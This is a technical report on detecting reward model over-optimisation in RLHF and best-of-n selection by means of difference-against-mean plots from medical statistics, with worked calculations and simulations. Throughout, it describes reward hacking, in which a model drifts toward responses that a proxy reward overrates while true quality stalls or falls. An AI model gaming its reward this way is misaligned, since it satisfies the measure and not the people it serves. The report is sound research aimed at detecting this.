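# Detecting reward model over-optimisation with plots of difference against mean

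## Reward models, over-optimisation and the plot of difference against mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number as a proxy for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare a limited number of responses in pairs, the reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and its scores then guide training on far more responses than people could read. This process is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

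The reward model is imperfect, and its mistakes matter more once a chatbot is trained to score highly on it. With hard training, the chatbot may drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, such as needlessly long ones. The score then keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. When quality falls, researchers call this over-optimisation, and they often use "reward hacking" for the wider problem.

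Medical statisticians have long faced a related problem when comparing two inexact instruments that measure the same thing. They usually use a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between two readings against their mean. For a reward model, one reading would be the proxy score P, which training or selection is meant to raise. The other would be a reference score G for the same response, which is more trusted but harder to obtain and is used only as a check. Both scores estimate the true quality T, which nobody observes directly.

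### Scores with no natural zero

Builders of a reward model usually start from an existing language model and give it a new output layer that returns a single number. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the response that a judge preferred. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices. In the form that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use, it reads

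Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them, by minimising the average of −log Pr(preferred response beats rejected response).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so the original and shifted scores fit the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, adds that the constant may differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

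The unit of a reward score is as arbitrary as its zero. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write the same formula with a noise parameter that divides the score difference, so doubling both the scores and the noise parameter leaves the probabilities unchanged. Different training objectives also produce different units. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured how much a score changes when the pronoun in a sentence about a worker switches from male to female. The average change was 26.975 points for one reward model and 0.002 for another. They attribute this gap to arbitrary scales and warn against reading it as a ten-thousandfold difference in bias.

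G can be meaningfully subtracted from P only if both are on a common scale. One way to achieve this is to standardise each score by subtracting the average score of a set of responses from the starting model and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Wolf and colleagues also standardise scores before they compare distributions. The average and standard deviation must then stay fixed throughout training, because recomputing them at every checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) would make the average difference zero each time, regardless of any change in quality. In a plot that pools many prompts, the arbitrary constant for each prompt would look like ordinary scatter. Subtracting each prompt's average removes this constant, but also removes any real difference in quality between prompts.

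### Ways of pushing on a score

Optimisation pressure is how hard a procedure selects or trains for a high proxy score. The simplest procedure is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest P. The language model's parameters don't change, and a larger n means more pressure. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) shows that the proxy-score quantile u of the chosen response has density n·u^(n−1). At n = 64, the chosen response is in the top 1% of the proxy's scores nearly half the time (1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47). A reward model that is accurate on the other 99% could therefore still misjudge many of the responses that best-of-64 returns.

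Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. It raises the probability of responses that score well, usually with a penalty for straying from the starting model. Wolf and colleagues train on

P(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses drawn from π, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of responses has moved. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely produce.

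KL divergence puts both procedures on one axis. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The bound is 0.64 at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.93 at n = 1,024, so each further unit of divergence takes almost three times as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues set a limit K on KL divergence and ask how large a K the preference data can support. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then optimised against the proxies. The gain in the larger model's score grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Raising K beyond about log M added little to the score and risked over-optimisation. An amount of optimisation that is safe for one reward model may therefore be too much for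 another trained on less data.

### Offset, gap and over-optimisation

A proxy reward can differ from the true reward without doing any harm. Wahi gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, an error known as constant bias or an offset. Every score is wrong by the same amount, so the ranking of responses is still correct and best-of-n picks the same response it would pick using the true reward. The constant doesn't affect reinforcement learning either, since it raises the objective equally for every response.

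The gap is the average of P − G over a set of responses, and it may be worrying if it grows. *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of agents that learn to operate a computer, reports one gap that stayed nearly constant and one that grew. A reward model, which the agent was learning to satisfy, and a rule-based check each judged every training attempt. With a reward model called OS-Themis, the pass rate stayed well below the rule-based one throughout, by 16.9 points at the start and 13.9 at the end, which is close to a constant offset. With another, CUAJudge, the reward model's pass rate rose by 30.1 points over 75 training steps while the rule-based rate rose by 5.1, so the gap grew by 25 points.

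But the rule-based rate also rose. Averaged over the three applications in the study, the CUAJudge agent got slightly better at its tasks, so the gap was large and growing without over-optimisation in the strict sense, in which P goes up while T goes down. Noise alone can widen a gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains a toy model in which the proxy equals the reference plus independent noise. In this model, harder selection on the proxy favours larger positive noise, so the proxy increasingly overstates the reference, but the reference score never falls.

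For the average true reward to fall as n grows, the proxy must give its highest scores to bad outputs. Wahi computed an example exactly, for a language model with only five possible outputs. The output with the highest proxy score, 1.00, has a true reward of 0.10 and appears on average once in 200 draws. With a single draw, the average true reward is 0.31. Best-of-n raises it to about 0.68 at moderate n, because the draws often include good outputs and seldom include the bad one. When n reaches the thousands, the draws almost certainly include the bad output, so best-of-n selects it and the average falls towards 0.10.

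Researchers usually look for over-optimisation by tracking mean P and mean G as optimisation pressure increases. Wolf and colleagues object that comparing means can miss what happens among the highest-scoring responses, which are the ones that get selected. This is a reason to examine responses individually.

### Two peak-flow meters

The plot comes from a comparison of medical instruments. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) measured how fast 17 of Bland's colleagues and relatives could breathe out, twice with a large Wright peak-flow meter and twice with a smaller version. They compared the meters using only the first reading from each. The correlation was 0.94, which most researchers of the time would have reported as good agreement.

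On average, the large meter read 2.1 litres a minute lower than the other, which is trivial, but the individual differences had a standard deviation of 38.8. Bland and Altman took the mean difference plus and minus two standard deviations, which gave −79.7 to 75.5 litres a minute, and called these values the limits of agreement. About 95% of differences should fall between them if the differences are normally distributed. The two meters could therefore differ by nearly 80 litres a minute for the same person, which is too much for clinical use.

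They objected to correlation because it measures how closely points follow any straight line, whereas agreement requires the points to lie on the line where both readings are equal. A caliper that gave half of every skinfold thickness would correlate perfectly with one that gave the whole. *Assessing Agreement Between Methods Of Clinical Measurement*, a later teaching version of the paper from the University of York, shows that adding 100 to every reading of the small meter leaves the correlation at 0.94. Correlation also depends on the range of the sample. It was 0.88 among people below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above, both lower than the 0.94 for everybody together.

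These objections do not all apply equally to reward models. A doctor whose reading is 100 litres too high may treat the wrong patient, but a reward model that adds 100 to every score does no damage, so it hardly matters here that correlation is unaffected by a constant offset. Correlation's dependence on range seems more serious than it was in 1986, because optimisation crowds responses into the upper part of the scale. That alone can lower the correlation between P and G, even when the proxy is as accurate as before.

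The settings also differ in how the samples were chosen. Best-of-n chooses responses for their high P, so it also selects for errors that raise P, whereas the 17 people were not chosen for high readings on the small meter.

### The plot on six responses

This example uses six invented responses, each with two scores, P and G, on a common scale from 0 to 10. The difference is P − G and the mean is (P + G)/2.

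| Response | P | G | Difference | Mean | Fitted difference | Absolute residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.9 | 3.1 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 6.7 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| E | 6.9 | 7.1 | −0.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| F | 8.9 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Each response is one point, with the mean of its two readings on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. Bland and Altman chose the mean because it is the best available estimate of the true value, and because plotting the difference against either reading alone creates a spurious relation.

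The gap, which is the mean of the six differences, is 0.6. Their standard deviation is 0.84, so the limits of agreement are 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.84, or −1.04 and 2.24. The plot shows the gap and the two limits as horizontal lines. The correlation between P and G is 0.96, but correlation does not measure agreement.

Horizontal lines assume that the disagreement is the same at every level of quality. To check, fit a straight line by least squares with the difference as the outcome and the mean as the predictor:

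slope = Σ(mean − 5)(difference − 0.6) / Σ(mean − 5)² = 5.6 / 28 = 0.20

The fitted difference is −0.4 + 0.20 × mean. At a mean of 2 the scores agree on average, and at a mean of 8 the proxy is 1.2 points higher. A slope further from zero than chance would explain is evidence of proportional bias, a systematic difference that grows or shrinks with the level of quality. Six points are too few to provide that evidence here, because the standard error of the slope is 0.15 and a slope this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Sixty responses with the same pattern would reduce the standard error to 0.04 and leave little doubt about the bias.

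A separate regression tests whether the scatter changes with the mean, which statisticians call heteroscedasticity. A residual is the vertical distance of a point from the fitted line, and the last column of the table gives its absolute value. If the points spread out towards the right, these absolute residuals grow with the mean. Here they do, with a slope of 0.11 (standard error 0.05), although this is again only suggestive with six points. According to *The Half-Normal distribution method for measurement error*, Altman proposed this technique in 1993 for data such as fetal measurements, whose average and spread both change with the age of the pregnancy. Bland and Altman brought it into studies of agreement in 1999.

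The same regression can give sloping limits instead of horizontal ones, as *How do I estimate limits of agreement* shows with blood glucose readings. If the errors are normally distributed, multiplying the fitted absolute residual by √(π/2), about 1.25, gives a standard deviation. In the invented data, the limits are then roughly −0.5 to 0.5 at a mean of 2 and −0.95 to 3.35 at a mean of 8. The single pair of limits, −1.04 to 2.24, was too wide for the poor responses and too narrow for the good ones.

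Medical researchers routinely report both tests. *Validation of a Revised V-Slope Algorithm for Automated First Ventilatory Threshold Detection* compares automated and manual readings of oxygen uptake during exercise in 262 people, and finds a slope of 0.05 for the differences (p = 0.002) and 0.06 for the absolute residuals (p < 0.001). Switching to percentage differences removed the changing scatter but left the proportional bias. Bland and Altman recommended logarithms for this kind of data in 1986. Percentages and logarithms both need a scale with a true zero, so neither works for a reward model's Bradley–Terry scores, which have no true zero and can be negative.

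### From disagreement to warning

Researchers have drawn these plots for language models that act as judges. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compares a model's relevance scores for search results with human scores. The model was more lenient by about 0.28 on average, with limits of agreement from about −2.1 to 1.62. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) plots one point per search query and finds more bias and wider limits where many similar queries cluster. In both studies the judge scored a fixed set of texts, and no model was being trained against its scores. No published study appears to have run the slope test on a reward model as optimisation pressure increased.

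A slope, or a widening scatter, should arguably be a warning sign of over-optimisation. Selection moves responses towards the top of the proxy's scale. A positive slope means that the proxy overrates responses most at the upper end of the plot, so selection pushes the model towards the responses whose scores are most inflated.

The six responses give some reason to doubt that a positive slope and widening scatter indicate over-optimisation. Their plot has both, yet best-of-six would return F, which ties with E for the highest reference score. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n depends on the proxy only through the ranking it produces, so doubling every P would tilt the plot steeply without changing any selection.

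Their results on scatter are even harder to reconcile with the simple reading. In simulations where the spread of the proxy's errors grew with true quality, the selected response was still improving at the largest n tried, 512, in all six settings. When the spread was largest for poor responses, the true quality of the selected response eventually fell in four settings, and in the worst of them it ended below that of a random pick. This is because a poor response with a very uncertain score is more likely to come top by luck. On that evidence, the danger sign is a fan that opens to the left, while one that opens to the right may be harmless. However, the simulations related the spread to true quality, and the plot can only show it against the mean of P and G.

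Evidence from real reward models has to come from experiments that tracked a proxy and a reference together under increasing optimisation pressure but were not designed to test this plot. The sections below use the published numbers to work out what the plot would have shown, and mark any figure derived this way as this report's own calculation.

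## A calorie-counting app: what a slope does and does not show

The line on a difference-against-mean plot can slope when there is no proportional bias, and it can be flat when there is. Medical statisticians have argued over this for decades, and one of their clearest examples is a smartphone app that estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph. In *The Bland-Altman method should not be used*, Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) first tried the plot on simulated data, where they knew the right answer, and then compared the app with a dietician who weighed the food.

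### A bias behind a flat line

In the simulation, the true value T is spread evenly between 25 and 50. The reference G equals T plus a very small error. The measurement under test, which corresponds to the proxy, is

P = 7 + 0.75 × T + noise

where the noise has a variance of about 23. The factor of 0.75 compresses the scale, so that P is on average 0.75 too high when T is 25 and 5.5 too low when T is 50. An unbiased measurement would have a constant of 0 and a factor of 1.

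Taffé and colleagues tried to recover the 7 and the 0.75 in two ways. They fitted a line to the difference-against-mean plot and converted it into the same terms, and they ran an ordinary regression of P on G. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | True value | Difference-against-mean plot | Regression on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7 | −2.2 (−7.4 to 3.0) | 5.4 (0.8 to 10.0) |
| Factor | 0.75 | 0.99 (0.86 to 1.13) | 0.79 (0.67 to 0.91) |

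Both regression intervals contain the true value, but neither interval from the plot does. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to a plotted line with a slope of about −0.01. A researcher relying on the plot would have concluded that P reads about two units low at every level, when it is correct on average at 28 and more than five units low at the top of the range.

The real data showed a similar contrast. *Performance of the Digital Dietary Assessment Tool MyFoodRepo* (Zuppinger, Taffé and colleagues, 2022) had compared 189 of the app's records with weighed food diaries. On the difference-against-mean plot, the fitted line was almost flat and close to zero, which made the app look nearly unbiased. But when Taffé and colleagues regressed the differences on the dietician's values instead, they found that the app overestimated the calories in foods below about 200 kilocalories and underestimated them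 in those above that.

The foods formed two clusters, one on each side of 200 kilocalories, so Taffé and colleagues repeated the analysis for each. This time the plot and the regression gave conflicting results. For the low-calorie foods, the plot suggested that the app underestimated calories up to about 60 kilocalories and overestimated them after that. According to the regression, the app overestimated calories, mostly for the lowest-calorie foods, and became accurate near 200. For the higher-calorie foods, the plot suggested overestimation above 700 kilocalories, whereas the regression showed an underestimate that kept growing above 400.

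Taffé and colleagues trust the regression because they assume the dietician's values are almost exact. Her scale was accurate to the gram, and weighing the same plate again would have given nearly the same result, though they had no repeated measurements to confirm this.

### A test of equal variances

A short piece of algebra explains the failure in the simulation. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the two plotted quantities divided by the variance of the horizontal one. For this plot, the covariance is

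Cov(P − G, (P + G)/2) = ½ [Var(P) + Cov(P, G) − Cov(G, P) − Var(G)] = ½ [Var(P) − Var(G)]

because the two middle terms cancel. Dividing by the variance of the mean gives

slope = 2 [Var(P) − Var(G)] / [Var(P) + Var(G) + 2 Cov(P, G)]

The denominator is the variance of P + G, which cannot be negative, so the sign of the slope depends only on which score varies more. For the six invented responses in the previous section, the squared deviations from the average add up to 34.48 for P and 23.28 for G. Half the difference is 5.6, which is the numerator of the slope calculated there.

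In the simulation, P and G have almost equal variances. T has a variance of 52.1. Compression reduces the part of P's variance that comes from T to 0.75² × 52.1 = 29.3, and noise adds about 23.2, for a total of 52.5. G, which is T with hardly any noise, has a variance of 52.2. The expected slope, calculated here from these settings, is 0.002. It would have been −0.29 with compression alone and +0.20 with noise alone.

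A noise variance of 22.8 would have made compression and noise cancel exactly, so Taffé and colleagues may well have chosen 23 for this reason. Their simulation proves that the two can cancel, but it doesn't show how often they do. The app's nearly flat line is some evidence that this happens outside simulations.

The algebra also explains the results in the two clusters. Over all the foods, the app's estimates varied about as much as the dietician's. Within each cluster the line rose, so the app's estimates must have varied more than hers, probably because splitting the foods narrowed the range of true calories without reducing the app's individual errors. Optimisation could have the same effect on a reward model, since it narrows the range of response quality.

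Testing whether the slope is zero is therefore the same as testing whether P and G have equal variances. Morgan and Pitman independently proposed this test in 1939, decades before Bland and Altman's plot. Arratia, Cabaña and colleagues (2025), in *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances*, use it to decide whether a simpler machine-learning model has forecast errors as steady as those of a larger one. The statistic is

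t = r √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

where r is the correlation between the sum and the difference of the paired values and n is the number of pairs. For normally distributed data with equal variances, it follows Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. In the six-response example r is 0.56 and t is 1.37, which gives the same probability of about a quarter as the test on the slope.

Chemists have used the same calculation to compare the precision of two methods. Yee (1987), in *Comparative precision of laboratory methods*, recommends Pitman's test for this when both methods measure the same samples, with sodium readings as the example. Yee takes a significant result to mean that one method is noisier, whereas a medical researcher who got the same result from a difference-against-mean plot would usually report proportional bias. The numbers alone are not enough to determine which interpretation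 is right. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, advise researchers to examine the two variances before using the plot.

The p-value also needs some care. Arratia and colleagues warn that the classic test performs poorly on heavy-tailed data and needs a correction when the scatter changes. With reward models, the scatter of P − G may well change along the plot, which is why the second test exists. Their correction keeps the same fitted line but replaces its standard error with the HC4 standard error, which estimates the variance at each point from its squared residual and inflates that estimate for points far from the centre. For the six responses, this raises the standard error only from 0.15 to 0.16.

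The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not, because an unusual prompt can affect all their scores. *Evidence of batch effects masking treatment effect in GAW20 methylation data*, a study of DNA methylation in families, ran the Pitman–Morgan test on one randomly chosen person from each of 140 families. The equivalent for a reward model would be to use one response per prompt.

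### What units and noise do to the slope

The slope's dependence on variances is a bigger problem for reward scores than for calories, because a reward score has no natural unit. If a researcher standardises P and G on the same responses that will be plotted, both scores have a variance of exactly 1, so the numerator of the slope is zero and the line is flat, whatever the proxy's faults. A researcher who restandardised at every checkpoint would find a slope of zero each time, and might take this as proof that no proportional bias had developed.

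Rescaling only one of the scores can produce almost any slope without changing which response best-of-n selects. In the six-response example, the slope is 0.20. Halving P changes it to −0.50, doubling P changes it to 0.85, and multiplying P by 0.82 makes it zero.

Noise in P can also produce a slope. If P equals T plus independent noise and G is exact, P has the larger variance and the line slopes upwards. Yet P is correct on average at every level of true quality, so there is no proportional bias. *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses* (Hopkins, 2004) gives an example in which the true values have a standard deviation of 5, one measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and another adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. Hopkins points out that the plot indicates bias for every pairing of these three quantities, though none is biased. He is right, but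 the formula gives small slopes of 0.02 and 0.08 for the two measurements against the truth, and 0.06 for one against the other.

Reward models are probably much noisier than that. If the noise variance is half the variance of true quality, the expected slope is 0.22, slightly more than in the six-response example. The toy model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* has this structure, so it would produce an upward slope even though selecting on the proxy never lowers the reference score.

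Taffé (2018), in *Effective plots to assess bias and precision in method comparison studies*, combines all these effects in one formula. If P = α + βT + noise and G = T + noise, with independent errors, then

slope = 2 [(β² − 1)Var(T) + Var(noise of P) − Var(noise of G)] / [(β + 1)²Var(T) + Var(noise of P) + Var(noise of G)]

The slope depends on the proportional bias factor β and both noise variances, so we cannot separate these three using a single observed slope. The constant offset α has no effect on it.

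In Taffé's simulation, the measurement stretches the scale by a factor of 1.2, and the reference's noise has twice the standard deviation of the measurement's. The plot has no visible trend. Taffé then removes the bias by subtracting the estimated constant from the measurement and dividing by the estimated factor, and the plot of the corrected measurement has a clear slope. The expected slopes, calculated here from the simulation's settings, are −0.03 before the correction and −0.24 after it. Someone who treated a slope as a sign of bias would therefore have misjudged both measurements.

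*Comparison of two dependent within subject coefficients of variation* describes Bradley and Blackwood's extension of the test, which checks in one step whether two measurements have equal means and equal variances. The extension suits comparisons between two laboratories that report in the same units, but it is less useful for reward scores because their means depend on an arbitrary constant.

### The dispute over the horizontal axis

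Taffé and colleagues recommend regressing the differences on the precise measurement, which puts G on the horizontal axis. Others had suggested this long before, and Bland and Altman (1995) argued against it in *Comparing methods of measurement*. They used 200 pairs of systolic blood pressure readings, one from the finger and one from the arm, the standard. The difference, finger minus arm, correlated +0.17 with the mean of the two readings, −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading. All three correlations were statistically significant. From the same data, one could therefore conclude that the finger device's excess grows with blood pressure or that it shrinks.

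They explain that each reading contains some random error. An arm reading that is too high by chance moves the point to the right on the plot and lowers the difference between finger and arm. One that is too low does the opposite, so the points slope downwards even when there is no bias. If two methods have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the expected correlation between the difference and the standard is −√[(1 − ρ)/2]. For the blood pressure data, with ρ = 0.83, this is −0.29.

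*Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003) shows the same pattern in 100 simulated pairs with no bias. The difference Y − X had a correlation of −0.06 with the mean, −0.31 with X and +0.21 with Y. Bland and Altman also warn against reading bias into an ordinary regression line. Regressing Y on X gave a slope of 0.84, significantly below the 1 that a naive reader would expect from two unbiased methods, because noise in X flattens the line.

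How large the spurious slope is depends on the noise in the reference. Take two unbiased scores with independent errors, P = T + e and G = T + f. Then

Cov(P − G, G) = Cov(e − f, T + f) = −Var(f)

and the slope against G is −Var(f)/Var(G). The noise of P has dropped out. If random error makes up a fifth of the reference's variance, an unbiased proxy will show a slope of −0.20, and a researcher could conclude that it overrates poor responses and underrates good ones.

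The same expression explains why Taffé and colleagues can use this axis safely. They require a reference whose true variation is at least 100 times its error variance, which limits the spurious slope to about −0.01. Their simulated reference easily meets that condition. Bland and Altman's example has no such reference, because blood pressure taken at the arm varies from one reading to the next. Bland and Altman acknowledge that unequal noise can tilt a plot against the mean, but they expect the effect to be noticeable only if one method has considerably more error than the other. That expectation is reasonable for two clinical instruments but doubtful for a cheap proxy and an expensive reference.

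Hopkins wanted to replace the plot with regression. In his main simulation, a manufacturer calibrates an instrument by regression against a trusted measurement, called the criterion, and a researcher then checks it on 400 new people. Regressing the criterion on the instrument gave a slope of 1.03, close to the correct value of 1, but the difference-against-mean plot indicated proportional bias, with a slope of 0.19 for the criterion minus the instrument, or −0.19 in the order P − G.

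The cause is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. Cesana and Antonelli (2023), in *Bland and Altman agreement method*, calculate expected variances of about 134 for Hopkins's instrument and 178 for the criterion, and an expected slope of −0.15. They regard the calibration itself as the mistake and would have used Deming regression, which allows for error in both measurements.

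With the same variances, the slope would be about −0.25 if the criterion were on the horizontal axis and zero if the instrument were. Hopkins's simulation therefore supports regression on the instrument, but not putting the criterion on the horizontal axis. People who cite Hopkins and Taffé together as critics of the plot can easily miss this.

The two also mean different things by "unbiased". Hopkins calls an instrument unbiased if the criterion averages, say, 60 among people whose instrument reading is 60, whereas Taffé calls it unbiased if the readings average 60 among people whose true value is 60. No instrument with random error can meet both conditions across a range of values. A developer who selects responses by P wants to know what quality to expect at a given proxy score. This is closer to Hopkins's question, so the best-of-n calculation in the next section puts P on the horizontal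 axis.

Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, argued for plotting differences against X when X is a reference method. Software now lets the user choose the axis. The manual page *Bland-Altman plot*, for the statistics package MedCalc, describes the mean as the original axis and Krouwer's as an alternative for a reference or "gold standard" method.

Batterham (2004), in *Commentary on Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, thinks that much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three tasks: calibrating an instrument, comparing two methods of similar standing, and checking a method against a gold standard. This seems right, but it does not settle the disagreement for reward models. G is more trusted than P, so the two are not of similar standing, but G is still far from exact if it comes from a person who might score the same response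 differently tomorrow.

The table shows how much the choice can affect the expected slope. The slopes are calculated here from the formulas above, for a proxy with noise variance 0.5 and true quality with variance 1. The first column is the true proportional bias, β − 1.

| True bias | Noise variance of G | Slope against the mean | Slope against G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.22 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
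| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.33 |
| +0.20 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.20 |
| +0.20 | 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.20 |

When the reference is exact, the slope against G is correct and the slope against the mean is too high. When the reference is as noisy as the proxy, the mean is the better axis. In the last row, a real bias of +0.20 appears as −0.20 against G, so a proxy that overrates good responses appears to underrate them. A researcher who does not know how noisy the reference is cannot rely on either axis, and measuring that noise requires repeated ratings of the same responses.

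### Fixing the scale on the starting model

The app and the dietician both measure in calories, so a factor of 0.75 between them would have a clear meaning on any given day. A reward model's score and a human rating share no unit, so the factor between them at a single checkpoint depends on the choice of scale. A change in slope between checkpoints can still be informative, as long as the scale stays the same.

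The slope requires the same safeguard as the gap in the previous section. Both scores should be standardised using their averages and standard deviations on the starting model's responses, and those values should stay fixed for every later checkpoint.

The slope is zero by construction on the responses that set the scale. Scoring a second sample from the starting model before any training is therefore worthwhile, much as Hopkins's researcher checks the instrument on people the manufacturer never measured. The slope in this second sample should be close to zero, and its distance from zero gives an idea of how much chance contributes. For normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.7, with 400 responses in each sample, the standard error of the slope is about 0.06, so a later slope of 0.05 would mean very little.

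Some researchers may prefer to convert P into the units of G by regression, which Bland and Altman accept when two methods have different units. This also works if they fit the equation to the starting model's responses and keep it fixed. But the line will start with a negative slope, as it did for Hopkins's calibrated instrument, so they have to compare later slopes with that starting value.

A fixed scale removes the artefact of standardising but cannot separate bias from noise. Suppose the noise variances are 0.5 for P and 0.1 for G, and true quality has a variance of 1 at the start. If training halves the variance of true quality and leaves both scores' errors unchanged, the slope rises from 0 to 0.12. If the noise variances are swapped, so that the reference is noisier, the slope falls to −0.12. A researcher could mistake either change for a new fault in the reward model. Reporting Var(P)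 and Var(G) on the fixed scale at every checkpoint, alongside the slope, would at least show whether the proxy's scores had spread out or the reference's had bunched together.

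## Best-of-n selection with known true quality: a worked calculation

Best-of-n changes which responses appear on the plot, and that alone can change the slope. This is easiest to see in a made-up model where the reference measures true quality without error (G = T). Figures below without a named source are calculated here.

### Selecting on a noisy score

In the first model, G follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is P = G + Z, where Z is independent noise with the same distribution, so P has a variance of 2. The correlation between P and G is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the noise variance divided by the variance of quality (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024). Here ε² is 1, so the correlation is 0.71. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same kind of model to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses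 to the quality lost by optimising against it. In our model, the proxy prefers the better of two random responses 75% of the time.

Suppose a response has a proxy score of 2. Quality and noise have the same distribution and contribute to P in the same way, so there is no reason to expect more of one than of the other. Their expected values must add up to 2, so each is 1. In general,

E[G | P] = P/2

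and the expected gap at a given proxy score is P − P/2 = P/2. The proxy overstates quality by 1.5 points when P is 3 and understates it by 1 point when P is −2.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves the version for any means and variances:

E[G | P] = E[G] + (P − E[G] − E[Z]) × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(Z)]

This is exact when the noise is normal. It implies that selecting for a high P selects partly for quality and partly for luck, in proportion to their variances. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes the term from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, whose other three mechanisms are extremal, causal and adversarial. It illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

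None of this requires a biased proxy in Taffé's sense, although the proxy here is biased in Hopkins's.

### From one sample to sixteen

With best-of-n, the selected P is √2 times the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This largest draw has mean m and variance v. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for m, which comes to 1.766 at n = 16. The formulas in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* give nearly the same mean, 1.767, and a standard deviation of 0.543, so v is 0.295.

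The quality of the selected response is P/2 plus a remainder that has variance ½ and does not depend on P. Therefore

mean P = √2 m, mean G = m/√2, gap = m/√2

Var(P) = 2v, Var(G) = v/2 + ½, Cov(P, G) = v

Putting these into the formula for the slope from the previous section gives

slope = 2(3v − 1) / (9v + 1)

| n | Mean P | Mean G | Gap | Var(P) | Var(G) | Slope against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
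| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.75 | +0.18 |
| 11 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.27 |

The slope is largest before any selection, when the gap is zero, and falls as the gap grows. Selection acts directly on P, so it reduces the variance of the winners' proxy scores. It reduces the variance of their quality less, because half of the original variance in quality is unrelated to P. The two variances are equal when v = 1/3, which happens almost exactly at n = 11. The line is flat at that point and slopes downwards for larger n.

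A researcher who treated each n as a checkpoint and tested 400 responses at each would expect overwhelming evidence of a slope at n = 1 (a t-statistic of about 10) and none at n = 16 (about −1.1). The proxy is the same at both points, but at n = 16 it overstates the quality of the chosen responses by 1.25 standard deviations of the original quality. A slope test at a single checkpoint can therefore fail to detect a slope just as the gap between the proxy and true quality becomes large.

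Putting the exact reference, G, on the horizontal axis, as Taffé and colleagues recommend, does not solve the problem. The slope against G is zero at n = 1, which is correct for an unbiased proxy, but −0.54 at n = 16. A mediocre response needs much more favourable noise to win than an excellent one does, so quality and noise, which are independent before selection, become negatively correlated among the winners. Someone who saw only the winners would conclude that the proxy overrates poor responses and underrates good ones.

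The slope against P stays at 0.50 for every n. Best-of-n chooses responses by P alone, so it changes how often each proxy score occurs without changing the average quality of responses with that score. This makes P the most stable of the three axes under selection. But the 0.50 comes entirely from noise, so like the 0.40, it is not a sign of proportional bias.

Standardising both scores on the starting model's responses, as the previous section recommended, here means dividing P by √2. The slope against the mean then starts at 0 and falls to −0.52 at n = 16, while the gap grows from 0 to 0.52. A test on 400 responses would easily detect this slope, but a simple reading of the plot would lead one to expect a positive slope when a proxy increasingly overrates the responses it selects.

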